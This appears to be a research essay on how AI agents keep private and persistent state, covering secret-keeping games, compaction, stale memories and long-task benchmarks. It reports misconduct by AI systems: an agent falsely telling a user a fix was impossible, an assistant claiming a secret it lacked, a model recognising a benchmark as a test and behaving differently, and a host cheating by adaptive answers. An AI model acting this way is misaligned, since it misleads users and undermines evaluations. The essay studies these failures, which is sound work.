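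reply(*t*) ~ π(*h*(*t*−1), message(*t*))

The agent's task is to choose a secret privately at the start and then answer by the rules of the game. They define two requirements:

- Consistency: there is some fixed secret for which every reply is correct.
- Secrecy: until the rules of the game settle the secret, at least one other secret also fits the conversation.

Their theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both. Suppose the visible pattern is P _ _ _ E T, so that "planet" and "packet" both fit, and the player guesses N. The correct reply is "yes" for "planet" and "no" for "packet". The agent sees the same conversation in either case, so it gives the same reply, or gives each reply with the same probability. It must therefore sometimes be wrong for at least one of the words.

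### Forking the conversation

Baldelli and colleagues had a simple program play four turns against each model, then copied the conversation several times. In one copy, the program asked for the secret. In each of the others, it asked about one of five candidates that fit the conversation, including the secret the model had revealed. To pass, the model had to say "yes" to the revealed secret and "no" to the other four, without having given the secret away earlier. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms.

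The researchers tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, with 50 games per condition. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models.

| What the model could read | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and a retrieval memory (four systems) | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All of its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
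| A private note that it could rewrite when it chose to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private note that the harness had it rewrite every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The retrieval memories stored the wrong information. One recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter H, but it could not include the secret word because the model had never written it in the conversation. The private notes that worked did contain the word.

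The diagnosis results are more mixed. GPT-OSS 120B scored 96 percent with a note rewritten every turn, but Qwen3-235B scored only 56 percent with the note and 82 percent when it could read all its earlier reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored no higher than 20 percent with any method. It often named the illness during the conversation, which more memory wouldn't prevent.

The Hangman results show that models need somewhere private to write, but not that they need to update a state. Private reasoning kept from earlier turns is a log that only grows, and it worked about as well as the rewritten note, though it took up about ten times as much text.

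### A host that always plays the same word

The theorem is false as stated. A counterexample is a host that uses "planet" as its secret in every game and answers each guess by checking the letters of that word. The host reads only the public conversation. It is consistent because every reply is correct for one fixed secret, and it meets the definition of secrecy because other words also fit until the guesses single out "planet". The proof compares a case in which the secret is "planet" with one in which it is "packet", but the second case never arises for this host.

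A model that always gave and defended the same word would also pass the forked test, and real models come close to doing this. GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word, and the 20-billion-parameter version favoured "python".

Of course, anyone who has played this host once knows its word. To rule it out, the theorem needs a further assumption, that the agent draws its secret at random and that the draw can't be worked out from the conversation. The reply of a public-only agent then has the same probabilities whichever secret it drew:

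P(reply | conversation, secret *s*) = P(reply | conversation, secret *s′*)

The agent can't be consistent for both *s* and *s′*, because it would always have to give one reply for *s* and a different one for *s′*. If "planet" and "packet" are equally likely, its reply to the guess N will match the word it drew at most half the time.

This assumption also excludes some methods that would work against an ordinary user. A host could use a complicated fixed rule to derive its word from the exact wording of the user's first message. The word would usually differ between games, and a user who didn't know the rule couldn't predict it. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a model could record its object in the visible conversation in encoded form. The encrypted reasoning in Codex's log could serve this purpose.

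A random choice can't affect an agent's later replies if it leaves no trace in anything the agent reads later. A real unspoken commitment to such a choice therefore has to be stored, whether as hidden text, encrypted text or a state inside the model.

### Improvising a secret

Even with the extra assumption, the theorem doesn't imply that a user will notice anything wrong. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) describes a host that, at every turn, draws a new secret from those that fit its earlier answers, uses it to answer, and then forgets it.

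Suppose the possible words are "cat", "dog" and "cow", and the player asks whether the word contains an O. A host that chose a word at the start and a host that improvises both say "yes" with probability two-thirds. After a "yes", each host is as likely to end up with "dog" as with "cow". Every possible game has the same probability with either host, so the player can't tell from a single transcript which one they played against. They can tell the hosts apart only by copying the conversation or regenerating a reply.

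But improvising well is hard. Kocakir and Ugurdag studied a game in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. At the start, 27,216 numbers are possible, but typically only 3,864 still fit after one answer and only five after four answers. In their simulations, a host that ignored the history contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79 percent of games. A host that took account of the history on 95 percent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 percent of games.

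Beating a perfect improviser took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as beating an honest host. But a host with no commitment can also cheat by always giving the answer that leaves the most numbers possible. This raised the average to 8.37 guesses without any contradictions. For a negotiator or an examiner, the freedom to cheat this way could matter more than occasional inconsistency.

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games in Turkish with ChatGPT's voice mode. In every game, the assistant claimed to have chosen a number but later contradicted itself, and the first contradiction came between the fourth and seventh turns. It also rejected a guess that was the only number still consistent with its answers. Each game ended with the assistant saying that it no longer remembered the number, or revealing one that conflicted with most of its earlier replies.

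Five games are a small sample, and the contradictions alone don't prove that the number was missing. A voice assistant can mishear digits, and models can compare them incorrectly. The assistant's failure to produce a suitable number at the end is better evidence.

### Reasoning kept between turns

A model can also make a choice and then lose it. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3, whose interface displays summaries of its private reasoning. The first summary showed the model choosing "galaxy". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave the word as "jungle", and the model answered "no". Apparently, the choice was in the first turn's reasoning, which the model could no longer access in the second turn.

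Kocakir and Ugurdag report that newer Claude models keep reasoning from earlier turns by default and that OpenAI lets developers keep it too. Models that keep their reasoning aren't public-only agents, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They can hold an unspoken commitment if they write it in their reasoning. The high Hangman scores with kept reasoning suggest that this works, although they come from older open models. OpenAI doesn't document whether ChatGPT's voice mode keeps reasoning between turns.

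Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a more reliable design, in which ordinary software chooses the number and scores each guess. The software never gives the model the number, so the model can't leak it. Before the first guess, the software gives the user a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the number and some random data. The hash doesn't reveal the number, but it lets the user check at the end that the software didn't change the number.

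Because the software writes this record once and never changes it, this kind of commitment needs private storage but no state update. A log with entries hidden from the user would be enough. Whether an agent may revise a hidden fact before anyone has relied on it is a separate question.

### Looking for a choice in the activations

A model might also represent a choice in its activations without writing it down. That choice would be the same in every run with the same text, as the contents of the key-value cache are. It could still be a commitment in the way that always playing "planet" is.

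Researchers have created models with this kind of commitment. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines 21 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a different secret word without using it. The method groups similar activations, selects the groups that appear only after this training, and ranks the vocabulary by how closely each token matches each group. For 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the top four tokens for at least one group.

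*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar results with a method that describes activations in words. The secret word appeared in the descriptions even while the model was still reading the user's question, before it had written any hint. These models hold an unspoken commitment, but training put it in their weights, and it is the same in every conversation.

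Other studies look for choices that models make themselves. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gives models two documents that support different answers. In a Qwen model, a single direction in the activations almost perfectly predicted which document the answer would come from, with a score of 0.994 where 0.5 is chance. The prediction was much weaker at the end of the prompt and at the start of the reply, and the signal became clear only when the model was about to give its answer.

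That is far from choosing a number on the first turn and keeping it until the tenth. To find such a choice, researchers would have to test whether the activations just after the model says it has chosen predict both its later answers and the number it finally reveals. They would also have to let the early wording vary between games. In Shkolnikov's experiment, every game began with identical text, so a probe had no differences between games to find.

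## Whether the state must stay consistent and current

An agent that stores a state also needs a rule for when to change it. If it changes the state too readily, it fails to carry out its plans and lets down people who relied on them, but if it keeps the state too long, it acts on facts that are no longer true.

### Plans that change without a reason

Other people make plans based on an agent's choices. If the stockroom agent tells a customer that the goods will come from a second supplier, the customer may cancel another order, and a colleague may clear a shelf for the delivery. Even if the two suppliers are equally good, switching back would then disrupt those plans.

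Compaction can make an agent drop a plan even when nothing has changed. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding session with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The user wanted mouse-selected text to copy without stray line breaks and spaces. The agent investigated and decided, in its reasoning, to intercept the program's own copy function. Compaction removed that reasoning before the agent had written any of the code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that there was no way to intercept the copy.

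Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction, changing how the history was shortened.

| What the model could read | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| The full log | 15 of 15 |
| A summary written by the model (the harness's default) | 13 of 35 |
| A digest of mostly recent material | 12 of 35 |
| Every visible message word for word, plus a tool for searching the old log | 24 of 35 |

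The last method is Woolford and Suzuki's own. It did better than the other two even when its search tool could no longer return the old reasoning, keeping the plan in 40 of 70 runs. The model could often infer what it had intended from what it later said and did. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, this restricted version kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, while the default summary kept it in none. Every default summary described the session as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy.

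The researchers chose this one decision from one session because it had gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often agents lose their plans. The example also favors consistency, because the old plan was sound and the belief that replaced it was false.

### Rewriting what nobody has seen

Interactive fiction offers a case against a fixed state. In a text adventure, the system usually invents a hidden world in advance, including the villain, the secrets and the intended plot. The player then wanders off. The system has to contradict its world, let the story drift, or push the player back towards the plot. In *Better Fiction via Retcon Planning*, the writer Gwern Branwen proposes that the system should instead throw the hidden world away from time to time and invent a new one that makes sense of what the player has seen. (A retcon, short for retroactive continuity, is a change to a story's past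 that fits its present.) The method has six steps:

1. Canon: the system keeps whatever the player has seen, said, done, inferred or been told.
2. Hypotheses: it holds everything else loosely, such as characters' motives, secrets and geography.
3. Resampling: at checkpoints, it generates several explanations of the story so far and continues each one into a possible future.
4. Selection: it scores them on qualities such as coherence, the player's freedom and believable characters, and marks down absurd coincidences.
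5. Compression: it writes the winning world on a small card, with its history, what each character knows, unresolved tensions and facts that the story must not contradict.
6. Forgetting: it deletes the planned future and continues from the canon and the card.

Suppose an innkeeper refuses the player's money. In the original world the innkeeper spies for a duke, but the player ignores the duke and sails for the islands. At the next checkpoint, the system can rewrite the innkeeper as a smuggler who wanted a favour from a traveller. The player saw only the refusal, which now serves the new plot. Compression and forgetting limit this kind of revision. If the system kept the whole new plot, it might fit the world so closely to past events that even trivial ones, such as a dropped cup, became clues.

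Branwen limits this freedom with a "commitment budget". A hidden fact that has had no effect is easy to change, but it becomes harder to change as the player sees more of its consequences. A mystery can't keep changing the culprit after the player has examined the clues. Suppose the clues leave three suspects and the player accuses one. If the game picks the culprit at random and never changes it, the player is right a third of the time. A game designed to favor surprising endings could make someone else guilty after every accusation, and the player would never be right even though the ending always fit the clues.

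Branwen knew of nobody who had tried the method with language models, and it would take a lot of writing, since each checkpoint involves several stories. It also relies on a fictional world containing only what its author puts there, whereas the stockroom agent can't decide that the parcel has arrived. The agent can, however, apply the same budget to its own choices. It can revise a tentative preference for one supplier without consequence until it has told someone or acted on it.

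### Keeping the record and discarding the interpretation

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested something similar on agents that learn from earlier tasks. Their method stores a record of each task and its outcome. When a new task arrives, the model can write advice for it from the relevant records. The system deletes the advice afterwards because a mistaken rule can return even after someone deletes it. The rule affects what the agent does, and a model that later studies the record of those actions may infer the same rule again.

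They compared four kinds of memory on household, shopping and science tasks, with three open models.

| What the agent stored | Average success |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary advice | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries inferred from the records | 49.0% |
| Both records and inferred rules | 49.3% |

In a more direct comparison, both versions of the agent used fresh advice, but one then discarded it and the other stored it for later. The version that discarded advice did better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. The gain over records alone is harder to interpret, because the full method also learned which kind of advice suited each task.

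The result is a reason for an agent to rebuild general lessons from the record when it needs them, as long as the record survives. Ordinary compaction instead keeps an interpretation and removes the record from view. The result doesn't apply to promises, which an agent should not work out again for each task.

### Memories that no longer hold

An agent can be consistent with everything in its memory but wrong about the present. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but an assistant planning next week's commute should not suggest cycling.

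Their benchmark places 400 such pairs of messages in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Language models wrote the pairs, and people reviewed them. In half of the pairs, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of the user's life undermines a belief about another, as with the leg and the commute. Each pair has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third is a practical request that mentions neither message, such as a request for a commute plan for the week.

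In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage correct when both messages concern the same fact, and the number after it is for knock-on changes.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
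| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The newest of these models date from early 2026, and current ones may do better. The differences between columns are more informative than the totals. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised most of the changes, though it missed nearly a third of the knock-on ones. But when a question assumed nothing had changed, it usually accepted that assumption.

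LightMem, the best existing memory system in the study, retrieved the newer message for 77.5 percent of the false-premise questions but still failed on 99 percent of those, so finding the message wasn't the main difficulty. It had stored both the old and new facts without determining which was current. When a new message arrived, LightMem's search often found the old memory, but it classified only 3.3 percent of those memories as needing an update.

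CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, makes that decision when the message arrives. A model looks for older entries that the news might affect, including entries about other parts of the user's life, and marks each one as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown. This raised GPT-4o mini's average from 8.7 to 68 percent, but most of the gain came from the direct questions and false premises. On practical requests, CUPMem did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which simply read the whole history.

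Much simpler rules work when the new message states the new value outright. On a test of such updates, *TEPA* (2026) reports a score of 0.89 for a memory that kept only the latest value and 0.58 for one that kept adding entries. Deleting the old value matters even if the system ranks the new one first. *StaleBench* (2026) compares two memories that rank the same entry first for every query. When the entries' dates were hidden, a model's answers from the two memories still differed in accuracy by at least 29.5 points.

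Some of the failures in STALE are debatable. When a user who earlier reported a leg injury asks for help with a bicycle they ride every day, the leg may have healed. In another scenario, a user used to living in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during dry, hot weather. The benchmark treats this as proof that the user has moved, but they might be on holiday. In such cases, the evidence should make an assistant less sure of the old fact, and the best response may be to ask.

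### Notes that were never true

Some entries in a state are wrong from the start. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game Pokémon Blue with a harness that kept a summary and a list of goals in the model's context. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the TEA and spent many hours looking for it.

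The mistake apparently came from the training data, but the notes helped it persist. Google calls this "context poisoning". Once false information is in the goals and the summary, the model rereads it at every step, and it can take a very long time to undo. New observations help little here, because if the tea were in another building, the model would still fail to find it in this one. Google also blames poisoned notes for a strategy of letting every Pokémon in the party faint, which returns the player to the nearest healing centre at the cost of half their money. In a second run, the developer told the model to play as a complete newcomer, which prevented several such errors but may also have suppressed useful knowledge.

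These are anecdotes, and the report doesn't include how often they happened. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 compaction summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while carrying out tasks in simulated everyday apps. They used a second model to judge whether each entry had a source in a tool's output or the previous summary. The second model found no source for 3.4 percent of entries recording exact identifiers, compared with 67.7 percent of to-do items and 86.1 percent of requests listed as still open.

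They then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool output and 3 contradicted a tool output. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary reduced this to sending the list of movies, so the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

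Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary still contained about four because the model made up new ones each time. Correcting one summary therefore doesn't keep later ones free of errors.

Min and Chen's remedy is to delete unsupported entries after every compaction, which made agents somewhat more likely to complete a task in all three attempts. But this filter could also delete plans, which have no source in the environment either. In Woolford and Suzuki's session, for example, it could have deleted the decision to intercept the copy function, which came from the agent's own reasoning. Labelling each entry as an observation, an instruction or the agent's own decision would let the agent keep its plans without mistaking them for facts.

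An agent that records where a conclusion came from can also correct it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source did worse than an empty one. The stockroom agent that kept only the figure 0.80 also lacks the source it would need to correct that figure.

### Storing uncertainty

If the evidence is ambiguous, an agent can store several possibilities with a degree of confidence in each. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, use the example of an agent whose requests to an online service keep timing out. If it notes that the service has failed, it will avoid the service from then on, and so never discover that it had only hit a temporary limit on requests. Their system stores both explanations. When new evidence supports one of them, its confidence rises by the rule

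new confidence = 1 − (1 − old confidence) × (1 − strength of the evidence)

up to a maximum of 0.99. If "the service is down" starts at 0.7 and each further timeout has strength 0.5, confidence rises to 0.85, then 0.93, and reaches 0.98 after four. Evidence for a competing explanation cuts it to 0.25.

These numbers are not probabilities, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. A language model estimates the strength of the evidence, and the confidences in rival explanations don't have to add up to one. The rule also treats each piece of evidence as independent. Five timeouts within a minute probably have one cause, so together they should count for little more than a single timeout.

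On household tasks in a text-based simulator, an agent with this memory succeeded 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.0 percent for the best rival memory system and 22.4 percent for an agent with no memory. The 59.9 percent figure is the best of six results, each using a memory built from a different amount of past experience. Three of the other five fell below 54.0 percent, so the advantage over the best rival is uncertain. On questions about long conversations, the system scored 42.4 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 41.0 for the best published result from a rival.

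When the researchers kept only the most likely explanation of each thing, success on the household tasks fell to 28.7 percent. When they kept all the explanations but hid the confidence figures, success was 51.8 percent. So about three-quarters of the difference between the single-explanation version and the full system came from keeping the alternatives, and the rest came from the confidence figures. The single-explanation version also did much worse than several ordinary memory systems, which suggests that it was a poor example of a system that keeps only one explanation.

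Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, use exact probabilities instead. Ordinary software performs the predict-and-correct calculation from the stockroom example, and the language model sees only the resulting probabilities, never the log. Their main test is a classic problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the right door 85 percent of the time. After hearing the tiger once, an agent that opens the other door can expect

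0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points

If a second sound agrees with the first, the probability of choosing correctly rises to 0.97, and the expected score to about 6.7.

GPT-4o with the engine listened 1.45 more times on average before opening a door, and chose correctly in 38 of 40 games. When it saw only the latest sound, it opened a door at once every time and was right in 32 games. It did the same, and was again right in 32, when it kept a written description of its beliefs. The engine's advantage is less certain than these results suggest, because the success rate was 84 percent in a separate batch of 25 games with the same set-up. In a harder simulation of attacking a computer network, the three agents' scores were too close to distinguish.

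The study also leaves out the most relevant comparison, an agent that reads a growing log. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to test one but didn't have the budget. Their engine also requires someone to supply the correct probabilities in advance, which is possible for a puzzle but rarely for an office.

Neither system has shown that it can keep up with a changing world. Belief Memory makes older entries less likely to come up in a search but leaves their confidence unchanged, so a fact recorded last month at 0.95 still has a confidence of 0.95. The Belief-State Engine has a step for predicting change, but nothing in its two test environments changed on its own, and removing the step made no clear difference.

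### How often to look

Suppose a fact changes at random at an average rate of λ times an hour and never changes back. The probability that a copy is out of date after *t* hours is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

At a rate of 0.1 changes per hour, an eight-hour-old copy is out of date with probability 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55 percent. The agent can calculate this probability from the time of its last look when it needs the fact, so nothing has to run in the meantime. It can also look again. The table compares some ways to do this over an eight-hour day.

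| When the agent looks | Number of looks | Chance that its copy is out of date when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Once, eight hours before acting | 1 | 55% |
| Every hour | 8 | 4.8% |
| Every minute | 480 | 0.08% |
| One minute before each of three actions | 3 | 0.17% |

The figures for hourly and minute-by-minute looks assume that the agent acts at a random time. Three well-timed looks do almost as well as 480 regular ones. For facts like this one, an agent doesn't need a continuously updated state as long as it knows which facts an action depends on and checks them just before it acts.

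Checking can be expensive, for instance if someone has to drive to a warehouse. It is worth the cost if

chance that the copy is out of date × loss from acting on it > cost of checking

If acting on a wrong stock count would lose $50 and a check costs $10, the agent should check once the chance that the count is wrong passes 20 percent, which takes about 2.2 hours at the rate above. If the count changes ten times as fast, the agent should check after about 13 minutes. The agent's world model therefore has to include roughly how fast things change.

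Looking first also fails when events are faster than the agent. If a price changes about once a minute and the agent takes five seconds to act on what it read, the price will have changed 8 percent of the time. The usual solution is to build the check into the action, such as an order that goes through only if the price is still the same. Other events are over before anyone looks. If a freezer warms up overnight and is cold again by morning, its thermometer will read normally even though the food has spoiled. Something has to measure the temperature all night, but it can be a cheap sensor whose log the agent reads in the morning.

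The hardest changes to handle are those an agent has no obvious reason to check for. An assistant asked for a cycling route, for example, has no obvious reason to check its memory for messages about the user's leg. CUPMem works out the consequences of a change when the user reports it, though it can't anticipate every later request. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) proposes that the model draft an answer, list what the draft assumes, and compare each assumption with its memory. This depends on the model noticing the assumption and finding the message about the leg.

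Both methods update the state in response to an event, either a new message or a new draft, so neither has to run continuously. Both also depend on news reaching the agent in some form. If a supplier goes out of business without notice, no message will prompt the stockroom agent to reconsider, and it may keep promising deliveries. To discover the closure in time, the agent must occasionally check facts it has no reason to doubt.

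## Whether missing state explains failures on long tasks

Models that can prove famous theorems still can't take over most office jobs. One explanation is that an employee learns the job over months, while a model with fixed weights starts each session with only its training and the text it receives. On this account, current models aren't full agents because they lack a persistent state. But a model can also fail at a long task because it makes too many small mistakes or wasn't trained on tasks that long, so the failures alone don't show which explanation is right.

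### The continual-learning argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the best-known advocate of the first explanation. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning, or learning after a model's release, is a "huge huge problem". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

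In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel argues that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if they can carry only written notes from one session to the next. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each reads any advice left by earlier students, tries to play, adds to the advice and leaves. However long the line, no text would let a newcomer play well on the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to go into a brain.

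This argument is more about skills than facts. A note can tell the stockroom agent that a supplier closes on Fridays, but may not teach it to sense when the supplier is bluffing. The argument therefore supports changing the model's weights, but is barely relevant to whether an agent should track its parcels in a log or in a latent state. The analogy also somewhat understates how useful notes can be, because each student in the line is a complete beginner, whereas a language model has already learned a lot about most office work. The model may be more like an experienced saxophonist sitting in with an unfamiliar band, who could learn a lot from a page of notes.

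Developers can also train a model in advance for a particular kind of work, but Patel doubts that this will lead to human-like workers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this effort would make little sense if models were about to learn on the job as people do.

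Patel has since changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AIs to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks they will soon automate AI research. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still argued that missing learning abilities make current models less productive, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

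Richard Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Engineers who update commercial models describe it as a practical obstacle. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张 reports that Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, has seen a model start to lose general abilities after a few hundred small updates that teach it to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves old abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

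Cost is another obstacle if every customer needs different weights. Patel estimates that a person running a private copy of a large model could use a hundred times as much computation per answer as a provider that serves thousands of requests at once. Large companies could send enough requests of their own to keep a private copy busy.

Akinrele and colleagues make a broader academic version of the claim. They list a gap in current systems: memory stays mostly outside the model and does not form a "continuously evolving cognitive state". This describes how the systems are designed, but showing that the design limits what agents can do would require a task at which agents with external memory fail and agents with internal memory succeed.

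### Mistakes that add up

The simplest rival explanation needs no reference to memory. Suppose each step of a task goes right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*, which falls to one half at

*n* = ln 2 / (−ln *p*)

| Mistakes per step | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 steps |
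| 1 in 1,000 | 693 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 steps |

A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can do tasks ten times as long with the same memory. Real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, which lets them do even longer tasks. Success on short tasks and failure on long ones therefore doesn't show whether an agent forgets things or just errs at a steady rate. If the rate of mistakes within a run jumps when early material drops out of the prompt, forgetting is a likely cause.

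Training matters too, since the log-based agent in the IterResearch experiments improved when it learned from better examples, without any change to how its memory worked. In 张's account, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, says that weak judgement still limits models in research and engineering. Poor tools can also look like poor memory. For example, an agent without a reminder system has to work out again each morning whether to follow up on an order.

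### Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tried to isolate the effect of task length by making every step easy. A model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. It finds suppliers on the web, orders by e-mail, sets prices, and directs a second model that restocks the machine and collects the cash. Goods arrive a few days after an order, and the model is notified by e-mail. Simulated customers respond to prices, the weather, the day of the week and the range of products.

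A run lasts 2,000 messages unless the business fails to pay its fee for ten days in a row. At each step, the model sees the last 30,000 tokens of its log. It can also store any amount of information in a scratchpad, a table of named entries and a searchable database. The score is the value of the business's cash and unsold stock at the end of the run. The results table shows each model's average score over five runs.

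| | Average | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average but made money in only three of its five runs. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, it acted as though its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so the second model had nothing to put in the machine. It also wrongly believed that, under the rules, ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that it was closing down. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it tried to contact the FBI.

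In this run, the agent had a world state, but it was false. No e-mail had announced the goods, and a tool that lists stored stock would have shown they weren't there. A persistent state would have kept the same false belief from day to day. As with the stale and false notes described earlier, the agent needed to check before acting.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when failures occurred and when the context window filled up, and took this to suggest that memory limits weren't responsible. The evidence is weaker than that, because the oldest messages only begin to drop out when the window first fills. An e-mail from day 40 drops out some time after day 40, regardless of when the window first filled. Most runs used around 25 million tokens. If about half of the 2,000 messages were calls to the model, that is 25,000 tokens per call, so the window was probably close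 to full for most of the run. A better test would check, for each failure, whether the fact the agent needed was still in the window.

Claude's use of its notes is also hard to interpret. In its most successful run, it wrote a long summary to the scratchpad every day and never read one back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing helped the model reason, like a chain of thought. But each summary entered the log as part of the tool call, so recent ones would have stayed in the model's context without being retrieved. The model may in effect have kept a written state that it updated each day.

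### A simulated year and three real days

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a year and scores the bank balance at the end. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. Agents get better tools for notes and reminders. A one-year run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Epoch AI describes the total context as many millions of tokens. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary of the benchmark, the agent's instructions state a context limit of 69,000 tokens, with automatic trimming. By the end of the year, the agent can therefore see only a small part of what has happened and has to rely on notes for the rest.

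Andon Labs reports that the best 2026 models use their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of deterioration, whereas in the original benchmark every model, on average, eventually stopped selling. Fixed weights and written notes can therefore be enough to keep a simple business going for a year. The models and the note-taking tools both improved between the two versions of the benchmark, so the comparison can't show which was responsible for the better results.

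GPT-6 Astra has the highest average on Vending-Bench, at $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5's $11,182. All these models had the same memory tools, so the differences come from the models themselves, including how well they use their notes. A good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, and much of the gap between that and what the models earned seems to come from how they find suppliers and bargain.

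Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, and forgetting had little to do with it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model knew it was in a test and recalled details of the customer simulation from the benchmark's own paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices.

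*AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, notes that it is hard to tell from final profits why an agent succeeded or failed. Profits are also a poor measure of how well an agent learns something unfamiliar, since every model already knows a lot about shops. Patel proposes measuring this more directly, by how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. He says people still do this much faster than current AIs.

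Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* puts agents in a real market, where they have to find out what strangers will buy. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the first results, published on December 5. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, at $89, but made no sales. One of the other businesses, which offered same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

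This is a poor result, but few human founders would have made a profit in 77 hours either. The period is also too short to show much about memory, because an agent that fails that quickly may have had a bad business idea or too little time to learn from its first customers.

### What agents with logs and notes now do

The research organisation METR measures progress on long tasks by a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated the best model's time horizon at about 50 minutes. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

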